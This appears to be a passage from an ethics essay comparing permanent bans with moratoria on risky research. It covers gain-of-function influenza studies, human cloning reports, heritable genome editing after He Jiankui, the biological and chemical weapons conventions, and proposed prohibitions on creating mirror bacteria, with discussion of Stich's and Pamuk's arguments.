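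According to Selgelid, Arturo Casadevall and colleagues replied that only the ferret experiments could show with certainty that H5N1 can spread between mammals. This may be true, but it answers a narrow question. The test in the health department's 2013 rule was whether a safer method could address "the same scientific question", which favours whoever defines the question. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted to ask instead whether safer work could bring the same benefits to public health. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, similarly argued that the 2017 framework overlooked how different experiments can serve the same values.

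Lipsitch and Galvani, who criticized the ferret studies, argued that the results might not apply to humans, which would reduce the benefits. Imperiale and Casadevall responded that this would reduce the risks as well, since a virus that spreads only between ferrets cannot start a human pandemic. The reply is fair, but the doubt reduces the benefits more than the risks. Health officials need a reliable prediction before they can act on it, but even an unreliable one is enough reason for caution when the possible loss is so large.

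### Permanent for which experiments?

In February 2015, four months into the funding pause, Lipsitch published an essay in Scientific American under the headline *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent*. His proposal was narrower than the headline suggests. He wanted to end the creation of new influenza viruses that are both deadly and contagious, because he thought them exceptionally risky and of little use to public health. He thought other paused experiments, such as adapting SARS and MERS viruses to laboratory animals, might be different, and wanted an independent, quantitative analysis of their risks and benefits before they continued.

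Lipsitch's case for a permanent ban depends on conditions in 2015. He pointed out that scientists could not tell from a virus's genes whether it would spread, and that surveillance in the wild was very limited. Both prediction and surveillance could improve, and a universal vaccine would make an accident much less deadly. A ban based on these reasons is open to revision, unlike the ban on experimenting on unwilling people.

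Setting no end date may still be sensible. During the pause, analysts could learn something about the chance of an escape by studying accident records and modeling outbreaks, without making new viruses. But nobody can safely measure how many people a new strain would kill, which is the most uncertain number in the estimate. If further waiting is unlikely to settle the question and a wrongly approved experiment could kill millions, a standing ban on the most dangerous experiments is better than a series of pauses.

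Selgelid's framework supports reviewing each study individually instead. He proposes eight considerations, including the importance of the question, the fairness of the risks and the views of other countries, and treats each as a matter of degree. No single failure rules a study out, because strengths elsewhere can make up for it. This suits the variety of the research better than a ban does. However, the framework sets no clear point at which reviewers must reject a study, so it would give little protection if they were too sympathetic to their colleagues.

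The 2026 policy combines the two approaches. Its opening says that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but a footnote to its definition of dangerous research tells readers to weigh any contribution to medical treatments against the possible harm. Deciding what counts as dangerous therefore involves the balancing that the ban appears to exclude. The White House must also review the policy at least every four years.

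Vague definitions make it hard to know how strict the ban will be. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording will cause confusion. Lipsitch himself said the policy could be too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the policy could weaken the response to outbreaks. The paused tuberculosis projects give some support to these complaints, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so an accident would be unlikely to cause the kind of sudden pandemic Lipsitch and Inglesby had in mind.

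The policy does not ban research done entirely on computers, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a prohibited foreign partner. This exemption makes sense for bystander risk, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but it does not address the harm that could follow if somebody else built the agent.

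## Why is cloning banned while embryo editing is debated as a pause?

Nobody can ask a child who does not exist yet to accept the risks of research, whereas virologists could in principle ask a laboratory's neighbours. This problem arises with reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with the same genes as another person, and with heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child and later generations inherit the change. Official advisers have mostly wanted to ban the cloning of children, while the best-known proposals on editing are for a moratorium. The laws on cloning and editing differ less than the debates about them.

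### Two American reports on cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. President Bill Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to examine the implications for people. Its *Recommendations of the Commission* concluded that trying to create a child this way was morally unacceptable "at this time", because the technique was too dangerous for the fetus and the child. Members also discussed psychological harm and damage to family life, but thought these concerns needed more debate. Whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently was "for the moment, an open question".

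The commission proposed a federal law against attempts to clone a child, with a sunset clause of three to five years. Before the law expired, an oversight body would report on the science and the ethics. The commission made the usual argument for a pause, that "time is an ally" because animal experiments would produce data while the public deliberated.

Clinton sent Congress a bill along these lines in 1997 (*Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*). Notes in the files of his Domestic Policy Council defend its five-year limit on the grounds that people had changed their minds about artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies. Campaigners at the organisation now called ETC Group objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all" and predicted that the law would lapse just as commercial cloning became possible. They were wrong about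 the timing, since cloning was still far too dangerous to try on people five years later. But they were right that a temporary ban differs from a permanent one, because a law that expires when cloning becomes safe offers little to someone who thinks cloning is wrong in itself.

The second report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), came from the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised President George W. Bush. The council considered cloning to produce children separately from cloning for medical research, in which scientists would make cloned embryos and destroy them to obtain stem cells. Seventeen members stated their preferences.

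| Purpose of cloning | Permit with regulation | Moratorium | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| To produce children | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Medical research | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Members then chose between two packages, both including a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. Ten supported adding a four-year moratorium on research cloning, and seven wanted to let the research proceed under regulation. According to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*, the eighteenth member had missed most of the meetings and took no position. The majority for a moratorium therefore appears to have consisted of three people who wanted one and seven who would have preferred a ban on research cloning.

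### Why the Council wanted both a ban and a moratorium

Supporters of the ban on cloning children argued that a moratorium might waste the country's best chance to prohibit the practice before anyone did it. Supporters of a moratorium on research cloning argued that the public was divided and the medical benefits were unproven. Four years would give scientists time to test the technique in animals and look for alternatives, and give the government time to design regulations. If Congress did nothing at the end, the moratorium would lapse, which favoured the researchers. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, continues if nobody acts.

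The seven members who wanted research to proceed doubted that anyone would learn enough by waiting. They argued that animal studies could not provide the necessary understanding of human disease, and that only doing the research could show its value.

The thesis that harm in the act calls for a ban and uncertain harm for a pause only partly explains the choice made by the President's Council on Bioethics. Most opponents of research cloning objected to the act itself, because they thought it was immoral to create embryos in order to destroy them. They wanted a permanent ban, as the thesis predicts, but the Council's majority recommended a moratorium because the country disagreed about whether embryos deserve that protection. The Council denied that it was treating one kind of cloning as worse than the other, and some members feared that research cloning might turn out worse because it could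 become routine. The choice between a ban and a moratorium therefore reflected how much people agreed, as well as what kind of harm they feared.

A moratorium meant to settle a moral disagreement is less likely to succeed than one meant to collect data. People may agree after four years of debate, but the long dispute over fetal tissue research gives little reason to expect it.

### Can anyone find out whether cloning is safe?

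The Council also rejected the 1997 commission's view that safety was a temporary problem. In experiments on six mammalian species, more than 89% of the cloned embryos transferred to females did not survive to birth. In one study of cattle, just under a third of the pregnant cows died of complications. These rates could fall as techniques improve, but the Council also had a more general objection.

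The President's Council on Bioethics argued that any trial of a new way to make children exposes a child to the risk, and that the risk should arguably be no higher than in ordinary conception. Animal studies cannot show that human cloning meets this standard, because the same cloning technique has given very different results in different species. The only direct evidence would come from cloning children, which nobody may do until that evidence exists. The Council concluded that there seemed to be no ethical way to discover whether cloning could become safe.

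A risk may justify a standing ban even when the act would be harmless if it went well, because a condition for lifting a moratorium is useless if researchers can meet it only by doing what the moratorium forbids.

IVF is the obvious counterexample. Critics once said that even trying to find out whether it was safe would be unethical, and it has since produced millions of healthy children. The Council answered that a fortunate result does not show that the first attempts were ethical. This answer is consistent, but it commits the Council to a standard that might have prevented IVF altogether. The Council also argued that IVF starts a natural process, while cloning has to reprogram an adult cell's DNA. New biological evidence could weaken that argument. For example, nobody had cloned monkeys from adult cells when the Council wrote, and Chinese scientists have since cloned macaques. The safety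 argument therefore supports a very long halt better than a permanent one.

### Cloning in law

International agreements on cloning rely more on human dignity than on safety. In January 1998, the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, opened for signature a protocol that forbids any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The first objection in its preamble is that deliberately making such people treats them as instruments, though it also mentions medical and psychological difficulties. The protocol allows no exceptions and has no end date.

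In March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration asking states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, which allowed research cloning, voted against the declaration. Disagreement over research cloning had already blocked legislation in the United States. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* reports that none of the federal bills introduced after Dolly's birth became law, so Congress passed neither a temporary ban nor the permanent one that seventeen advisers had agreed on.

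### Heritable editing before and after He Jiankui

European governments restricted heritable editing before anyone could do it reliably. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, the 1997 treaty to which the cloning protocol belongs, permits changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. The convention binds only states that have ratified it, and Britain and Germany have not. Article 13 is a standing ban with no end date, but it remains open to new evidence because the convention requires a committee to hold scheduled reviews of the text as science develops. Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) reported that the committee kept the prohibition after a review.

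On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had helped a couple have gene-edited children. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make twin girls resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent transmission by washing sperm, so the girls faced the risks of editing without needing it. According to Cohen's *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, at least half a dozen scientists knew of his plans or the births and kept them secret at his request. China imprisoned him for three years. He now says his work led to three healthy children, but Zimmer (2026) notes that nobody has independently evaluated them.

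In March 2019, 18 scientists and bioethicists, including the geneticist Eric Lander, who led the Broad Institute, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making gene-edited children. Governments would pledge not to allow it for a fixed period, for which "five years might be appropriate". After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in an open international assessment of whether the use was justified, and had broad support among its people. The moratorium would thus be followed by something like a conditional prohibition that each country would apply for itself.

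The group said that it did not mean a permanent ban. But its proposal left open the possibility that societies would decide never to allow heritable editing for any purpose, as The Transmitter's *Prominent scientists call for ban on human gene editing* (2019) points out. The group also exempted edits to patients' non-reproductive cells, and BioNews quotes its reasons: those patients can give informed consent, and their descendants do not inherit the changes.

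### Objections from both sides

Some critics thought the moratorium was unnecessary. Schaefer (2019), in *A case against a moratorium on germline gene editing*, argued that it would be redundant in the more than 30 countries that already prohibited heritable editing, and that it might mislead people into thinking those bans would expire in five years, when none had a time limit. The American restriction is a partial exception, because it depends on spending laws that Congress must renew, which since 2015 have stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials of heritable editing. Schaefer's general point still holds, because replacing a standing ban with a five-year moratorium would weaken the ban, and announcing a moratorium alongside it makes the law harder to understand.

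Schaefer accepted that a moratorium might help in countries with no law, where researchers could otherwise go to avoid restrictions at home. Sarah Norcross, director of the British charity that publishes BioNews, doubted that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui, who had acted secretly and against a clear scientific consensus. Lander agreed that something like a moratorium already existed. He told Cohen that the aim was for countries to decide whether and how to go forward, and that they could enforce a voluntary pledge through "international opprobrium". Opprobrium would be a weak deterrent to someone who expects fame or works in secret.

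Other critics feared the moratorium would lead to approval. GMWatch's *Scientists call for moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019) reports that the campaign group Stop Designer Babies saw the proposal as part of a process for making the public accept gene-edited children. The group wanted a permanent global ban enforced by law because it believed the technology met no medical need and would revive eugenics. If the group is right about eugenics, proving that editing is medically safe would make the problem worse, because more parents would use it.

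Both groups of critics noticed that the proposal treated permission as a possible outcome. Stop Designer Babies considered this its main fault, but anyone who thinks some uses may be justified should see it as an advantage. The fear that a moratorium leads to approval remains untested, because governments never adopted the five-year pledge.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

A five-year moratorium beginning in March 2019 would have ended in 2024. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for ten more years. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), gene-therapy researcher Bruce Levine says that scientists lack the tools to make heritable editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The organisations also wanted governments to strengthen legal prohibitions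 and restrict access to the necessary equipment. Their statement has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

The signatories have a commercial interest in caution, because a scandal over edited babies could damage their members' business of developing treatments for patients' non-reproductive cells. But the laboratory evidence supports them. In a 2020 experiment that Zimmer describes, Dieter Egli and colleagues cut a mutation that causes blindness out of human embryos, hoping that the embryos would copy the healthy version of the gene, but only some did. In June 2026 ISCT, one of the three organisations, publicised a report that base editing, a newer method, repairs some mutations in embryos but creates others. Schaefer worried in 2019 that editing might be ready before a five-year moratorium ended, but it still isn't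 ready.

Meanwhile, companies have begun to pursue the technology. In August 2025, NPR (2025) interviewed Cathy Tie, whose company Manhattan Project was the first to announce publicly that it aimed to create gene-edited babies. By March 2026 she was running another company, Origin Genomics, and hoped to use state "Right to Try" laws to get around the federal restrictions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. A third company, Preventive, says it is still doing preclinical research. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that it is looking for locations abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. These plans strengthen the case for an international agreement, whatever its length. In November 2025, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms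 Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) responded to commercial efforts by repeating the call for a ten-year pause.

National laws have mostly moved towards prohibition. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions. None of the 106 explicitly permitted it. The table shows what three countries have done since He's experiment.

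| Country | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| China | Criminal code amended after He's experiment; research guideline in 2024 | Implanting edited or cloned human embryos is a crime; the guideline names conditions for considering clinical research |
| South Africa | Research guidelines in 2024 | Appear to permit heritable editing after ethical review |
| Japan | Law passed on 17 July 2026 | Up to ten years in prison for implanting an edited embryo; basic research may proceed after notice to the government |

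BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* shows that China's criminal code puts cloning and editing in the same clause. China's guideline on clinical research in germline genome editing is closer to a conditional prohibition. Its conditions, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*, include safety, effectiveness, broad social consensus and strict supervision.

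Baylis and Hasson (2024) argue in *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that South Africa appears to be the first country to explicitly permit the creation of gene-edited children. The guidelines require clear benefits to the individual and society, according to BioNews' *South Africa may allow heritable human genome editing*. Lawyers disagree about whether the country's National Health Act forbids such editing anyway. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Legal and Ethical Debate on Human Heritable Genome Editing* describes a disputed claim that the Act bans genetic manipulation only when it is done for reproductive cloning. On that reading, South African law bans cloning and leaves editing to the guidelines.

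Japan chose a criminal prohibition because the risks were uncertain. Science Japan reports that a government panel wanted legislation because nobody could yet properly assess the risks, and unexpected changes might pass to later generations. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* explains that researchers must submit plans for basic studies and wait 60 days before starting. Under the thesis, this uncertainty should have led to a moratorium. But the law still allows the laboratory work that might reduce the uncertainty, and parliament can change the law later, so Japan may lose little by omitting an end date.

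### Is the child wronged or put at risk?

An embryo will never be able to consent to heritable editing, so an objection based on consent alone would support a permanent ban. It would also count against ordinary conception, since no child consents to that. The President's Council on Bioethics acknowledged this difficulty and argued that cloners must show a compelling reason to proceed because they cannot ask the child. Medical research with children, who also cannot give informed consent, is limited in a similar way. Requiring a compelling reason supports a pause that ends when someone provides one.

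Defenders of cloning reply that the child is no worse off, because without cloning that child would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The Council compared cloning to drinking during pregnancy, which is wrong even if the child is later glad to be alive. The comparison fits some cases of editing better, because drinking harms a child who could have been born healthy, and a botched edit may harm a child who would have developed from the same embryo anyway. Physical harm can therefore be a stronger objection to editing than to cloning, although cloning has attracted firmer calls for a ban.

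However, parents who carry a serious disease might refuse to implant an unedited embryo, so an edited child may also owe its existence to the procedure. People can still act wrongly without making anyone worse off, as when a couple knowingly conceive a child who will suffer although they could have had a healthy one by waiting a month. But that judgment depends on the risks the couple chose to take, and it would change if the risks disappeared.

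The better argument for a permanent ban is that cloning wrongs even a healthy child. The Council feared that parents would come to treat children as products, and that a clone would inherit a genetic identity someone else had already lived. If these are wrongs, safer cloning would not remove them. The argument applies most clearly to cloning, because the parents choose the whole genome. It also applies to editing for height or intelligence, but much less to correcting one disease gene, which leaves the rest of the genome to chance. This is a good reason to treat the two technologies differently, though the distinction is not sharp. The Council conceded that cloning could also help some couples avoid a genetic disease, and that a few such cases might be morally defensible.

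On this view, a permanent ban on cloning and enhancement is compatible with a moratorium on editing to prevent serious disease. Couples who can already have healthy children by screening their embryos would gain little from editing, which is why some scientists see no compelling medical need for it. The case for editing is stronger for the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease.

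If the only objection to treating those embryos is the risk, a moratorium should end when the risk is low enough for the benefit to justify it. Ten years may be long enough to show whether an editing method reliably makes the intended change in embryos, but it is too short to follow a child to adulthood, let alone study that child's descendants. Whoever ends the moratorium will therefore have to decide without that evidence.

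## Can a feared catastrophe justify a permanent ban?

Making a biological or chemical weapon need not injure anyone. The harm comes later, if somebody uses the weapon, and states have destroyed large stockpiles that nobody ever used. Governments still banned both kinds of weapon in treaties with no end date, rather than pausing the work until they knew more. These bans count against the view that uncertain downstream harm justifies only a moratorium.

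### The weapons conventions

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* explains, and many of its members reserved the right to retaliate in kind. They could therefore keep making the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, commits its members "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological weapons. That wording makes no exception for retaliation or national emergency.

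The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its members also promise never to use chemical weapons, prepare to use them or help anyone else break the treaty, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). They must destroy the weapons and weapons factories they already have.

Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Chemical Weapons Convention lists research among the forbidden activities. The biological convention applies to germs and toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It allows a laboratory to grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but forbids a government from growing them to fill bombs. Under the chemical convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such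 as research, industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Water companies can therefore buy chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It covers agents that nobody has invented yet, so the treaties do not need updating for each new poison. Its weakness is that inspectors cannot see intentions. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to match the stated purpose, and it limits each country to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous ones for research, medicine and protection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no numerical limits and no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran its secret programme for years after joining.

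These treaties are standing bans that rest mainly on downstream harm, so the thesis is wrong if it means that such harm can never justify one. But the uncertainty is unusual because it concerns only whether a particular stockpile will ever kill anyone. Everyone knows what the stockpile is for, and governments had condemned that use since 1925, so there was nothing that a pause would have helped anyone find out. With recombinant DNA, scientists did not know whether the organisms were dangerous at all.

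The treaties are also less final than "never in any circumstances" suggests. Both have unlimited duration, but a member may withdraw with about three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

### Mirror organisms

Mirror life does not exist yet, so the objection to it rests much more heavily on prediction. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule in a cell at once. But scientists might eventually make one in a laboratory.

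In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) focused on mirror bacteria, which would probably be the simplest mirror organisms to make. Some of the scientists had long-term goals of creating such bacteria, and most had initially doubted that the danger was serious.

The argument against creating mirror bacteria starts with the immune system, which recognises microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Immune cells normally identify an intruder by cutting up its proteins, but in experiments mirror proteins have resisted being cut up and have not reliably triggered antibodies. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through the gut, the lungs and small wounds, and a healthy immune system clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until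 they killed their host. Animals and plants recognise microbes in similar ways, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect a very wide range of species.

A mirror bacterium would also need food, and many nutrients have a handedness that would make them useless to it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* grows well on those alone. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Adamala and colleagues compare it to an invasive species with few natural predators. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

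In early discussions of mirror life, the same isolation from natural life seemed to be a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) recalls that Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, in their book *Regenesis*, proposed mirror life as a contained system that would neither affect other organisms nor catch their diseases. Church later signed the *Science* article. A germ that cannot be infected or eaten would be convenient in a factory, but people took the danger of such a germ living in the wild seriously only after a detailed study of immunity and ecology.

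Making a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature might not contain it. Adamala and colleagues argue that the bacterium might evolve out of the dependence, and that once such a bacterium existed, removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients or crops, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem. *Microbial Primer* (2026), an introduction to mirror bacteria, likewise concludes that on current evidence neither containment nor countermeasures would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

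The danger is partly bystander risk, since a laboratory could release the organism by accident, and partly downstream harm, since somebody could repeat the published method without safeguards. The two are unusually hard to separate because a bacterium that multiplies in the wild can cause harm after a single release, whereas a nerve agent has to be made in bulk and then used on somebody.

### "Compelling evidence for reassurance"

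The *Science* article recommends a conditional prohibition, though it reads like a call for a permanent ban. It says mirror organisms should not be created "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance", that is, unless evidence emerges that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. The prohibition has no end date, and its "unless and until" form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

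Adamala and colleagues do not say who would judge the evidence or how much would be enough. They recommend regular reviews, but mainly to block new routes to mirror life as scientific advances create them.

It is also unclear whether anyone could meet the condition without first making a mirror organism. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026) quotes a note from the record of an expert meeting that the British government's science office held in January 2025: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". If that is right, the condition resembles the one for cloning children, for which the only direct evidence of safety would come from the forbidden act.

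The difficulty is smaller for mirror life. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce, and Adamala and colleagues encourage such work. Evidence that immune cells destroy mirror molecules would be reassuring, but probably not enough by itself, because it would leave the ecological questions open. Further evidence that immune cells ignore mirror molecules would strengthen the case for the prohibition.

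Governments and advisers have mostly responded with endorsements and meetings. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and conferences in Paris and Manchester that year discussed the hazards. The first firm government restriction on mirror life came in July 2026, in a footnote to a U.S. Government policy that includes the "creation of mirror organisms" in the dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. The restriction is stricter than the scientists' proposal because it sets no condition for lifting it, but weaker because it doesn't cover privately funded work.

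According to 虎嗅网, no government had banned mirror life by law as of September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still described the policy discussion as emerging and estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years. That leaves time to write a law before anyone could break it, but legislators have little reason to hurry while nobody can make the organism.

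### Is any conceivable catastrophe enough?

The fear of a new germ with no natural enemies predates concern about mirror life. During the recombinant DNA controversy, some people argued that all recombinant DNA research should stop because even a low-risk experiment might produce a killer strain of bacteria, and the loss would be enormous. The philosopher Stephen Stich called this the "doomsday scenario" argument. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, Stich (1978) accepted that the probability of a catastrophe was not zero but considered the argument sophistry. It depends on the principle that people should stop doing anything that might lead to catastrophe, which would end nearly all research. For example, no one can prove that the next compound a chemist makes won't be an uncontainable carcinogen.

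Stich adds that the argument has the same flaw as Pascal's wager. Pascal held that it is prudent to believe in God, since disbelief carries some chance of eternal punishment. But there might be a jealous god who punishes only Christians, so a remote chance of eternal punishment counts against belief too. Abandoning recombinant DNA research could likewise lead to disaster, for instance if the climate changed and nobody knew how to alter crops quickly enough to prevent a famine.

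Stich takes seriously a more moderate principle, which would stop an activity unless people know "with considerable assurance" that the probability of disaster is very low. This is close to what Adamala and colleagues ask for. Stich objects that the principle leaves out benefits, so it would stop a cure for cancer as readily as a trivial experiment.

The *Science* article mostly escapes these objections. It describes how a global disaster would happen and which experiments support each step, and it argues separately that the benefits would be small. Without this support, its remark that the scientists "cannot rule out" such a disaster would be the doomsday argument, since very little can be ruled out. Pascal's problem is also less serious here. The most likely way for the prohibition to backfire is that somebody makes a mirror bacterium anyway and nobody is prepared, but the proposal still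 allows research on detection and treatment.

Stich's own method brings out the difference. For a recombinant bacterium to cause an epidemic, he wrote, scientists must make a dangerous strain, it must escape, it must survive in nature, and it must compete with microbes that natural selection has been improving for a very long time. The probability of an epidemic is the product of the four, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

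P(epidemic) = P(dangerous) × P(escape) × P(survival) × P(competes)

The risk is the product of four probabilities, none of which can be more than 1, so the product of any two is an upper limit on the risk. Experiments can estimate the probabilities of escape and survival. In a hypothetical example where each is one in a hundred, the risk could not exceed one in ten thousand, even if the other two steps were certain.

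For mirror bacteria, the later steps offer much less protection. The bacteria could plausibly survive on nutrients that have no handedness. Competition with natural microbes made Stich's epidemic unlikely, but it might favour mirror bacteria, which few of those microbes could attack. With the same chance of escape and a 50% chance of each of the other three steps, the risk would be one in 800. Those odds are guesses, and more research could show that they are far too high, but nobody can yet use Stich's method to show that the risk is small.

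Stich also considers rules that count harms more heavily than benefits. He finds that such rules could not settle the recombinant DNA debate, because harming somebody means leaving them worse off than in the normal course of events, and people disagreed about whether the normal course included the research. If it did, a ban would harm the patients whom the research would have saved. If it did not, a ban would only fail to help those patients, while the research would harm anyone it killed. This problem hardly arises with mirror bacteria, since few patients seem to need anything that only mirror bacteria could provide.

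### From research to use

Many arguments for stopping research predict that people will misuse the results. Pamuk (2021), in *Risk and Fear*, finds that such arguments usually have a slippery-slope structure, and mentions killer robots and geoengineering as technologies that have led to calls to halt research. They run as follows:

1. Research on a technology will lead to its use.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against using it.
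3. Nobody should do the research.

The first premise is a prediction about politics as well as science, and it can rarely be proved or disproved. Stich thought such predictions were usually worthless. His example is the restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular places. Research on these enzymes was obscure until biologists realised that they made it possible to recombine DNA, which the researchers studying them had not been trying to do. Blocking that discovery in advance would have required stopping most of molecular biology.

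He also found it odd to ban knowledge because institutions could not be trusted to prevent its misuse. A government too weak to stop people from applying a discovery in plainly abhorrent ways is probably too weak to stop them from making it. He preferred to forbid the misuse and allow the research, roughly as the weapons conventions do.

This is a good objection to banning broad fields, but it doesn't account for changes in the number of people involved. Adamala and colleagues expect a first mirror bacterium to need large investments and major technical advances, so for now a government would have to watch only a few laboratories. A government that can do that may still be unable to watch the many more that could do the work once the method was published and the materials were cheap. If one escape is enough to cause the harm, a rule against misuse would come too late to prevent it.

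Pamuk accepts that scientific uncertainty makes it hard to show whether the slippery-slope conclusion is true, and asks whether governments may restrict research anyway. She adapts the ethics of research on human subjects to cover new technologies. Those ethics are a useful starting point because ethics committees do not wait for proof of harm. They can refuse a drug trial because it looks too risky, even if every volunteer might have been unharmed, and few people think this violates the freedom of science.

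Pamuk's first modification is to count the harm that a technology may do when people use it. Under American federal rules, review boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board can therefore refuse an experiment because it endangers volunteers, but not because its results could be used in ways that harm millions of people. Pamuk argues that restricting research to prevent such harms is permissible.

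She also argues, less convincingly, that public fear and anxiety can justify restrictions before there is enough evidence to establish the risk. Fear is a burden, and people may reasonably object to bearing it for somebody else's experiment. But people have also been afraid of vaccines, and restricting research whenever the public is afraid would reward whoever was best at spreading fear. Fear also fades, sometimes within a few years, as it did with test-tube babies. It is a better reason for a pause, during which people can find out whether they were right to be afraid, than for a permanent ban.

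Pamuk concludes that governments may restrict research before the harm is proven, which leaves open how long the restriction should last. The slippery-slope argument is compatible with both a two-year moratorium and a permanent ban. The choice depends on whether anything could happen during the halt to change either premise. Better treaties or policing might weaken the first, and evidence that the technology is harmless might weaken the second.

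### Where to stop on the slope

If research moves towards disaster in small steps, banning the last step may come too late, while banning the first may forbid most of biochemistry. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, John Evans, Craig Callender and colleagues (2025) look for places to stop in between. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, are synthetic biologists who also signed the *Science* article, and the other three are scholars of philosophy and ethics. All five agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They worry that the *Science* article will persuade readers to stop all research that leads in that direction, including work on mirror molecules, which could yield drugs that the body does not break down or attack.

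They propose barriers that pass two tests. Everyone must be able to tell which side an experiment is on, and the difference between the sides must matter morally. A rule that allows gene editing only for "serious" disease fails the first test, because people disagree about whether deafness is serious. A rule that allowed human cells in the embryos of less intelligent animals would fail the second, even if scientists could measure intelligence, because there is no good reason to stop at rats instead of pigs. The line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that children inherit passes both tests, and the group says it has held for fifty years.

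They then suggest five barriers for mirror life, ordered from the top of the slope to the bottom. A ribosome is the structure in a cell that makes proteins.

| Research would stop before anyone makes | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome from scratch | Halts the slide earliest | Blocks useful research on natural proteins and drugs |
| A mirror ribosome | Unmistakable; no mirror cell could live without one | Gives up a way to make longer-lasting drugs |
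| A wall or membrane around mirror machinery | Marks the point at which there is a cell at all | Very close to a living mirror cell |
| A mirror cell that can reproduce | People widely understand the danger of self-replication | Little reason to get this far if the next step is forbidden |
| A mirror cell that can reproduce outside the laboratory | Guards against uncontrolled spread | Relies on safeguards that may fail |

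Evans and colleagues decline to choose which step to prohibit, although they suggest that it could be the mirror ribosome for now. Scientists would stop when they reached a barrier, and experts and the public would decide whether to keep it there or move it further down. Each barrier would then work like a moratorium, and the final step beyond it would stay forbidden.

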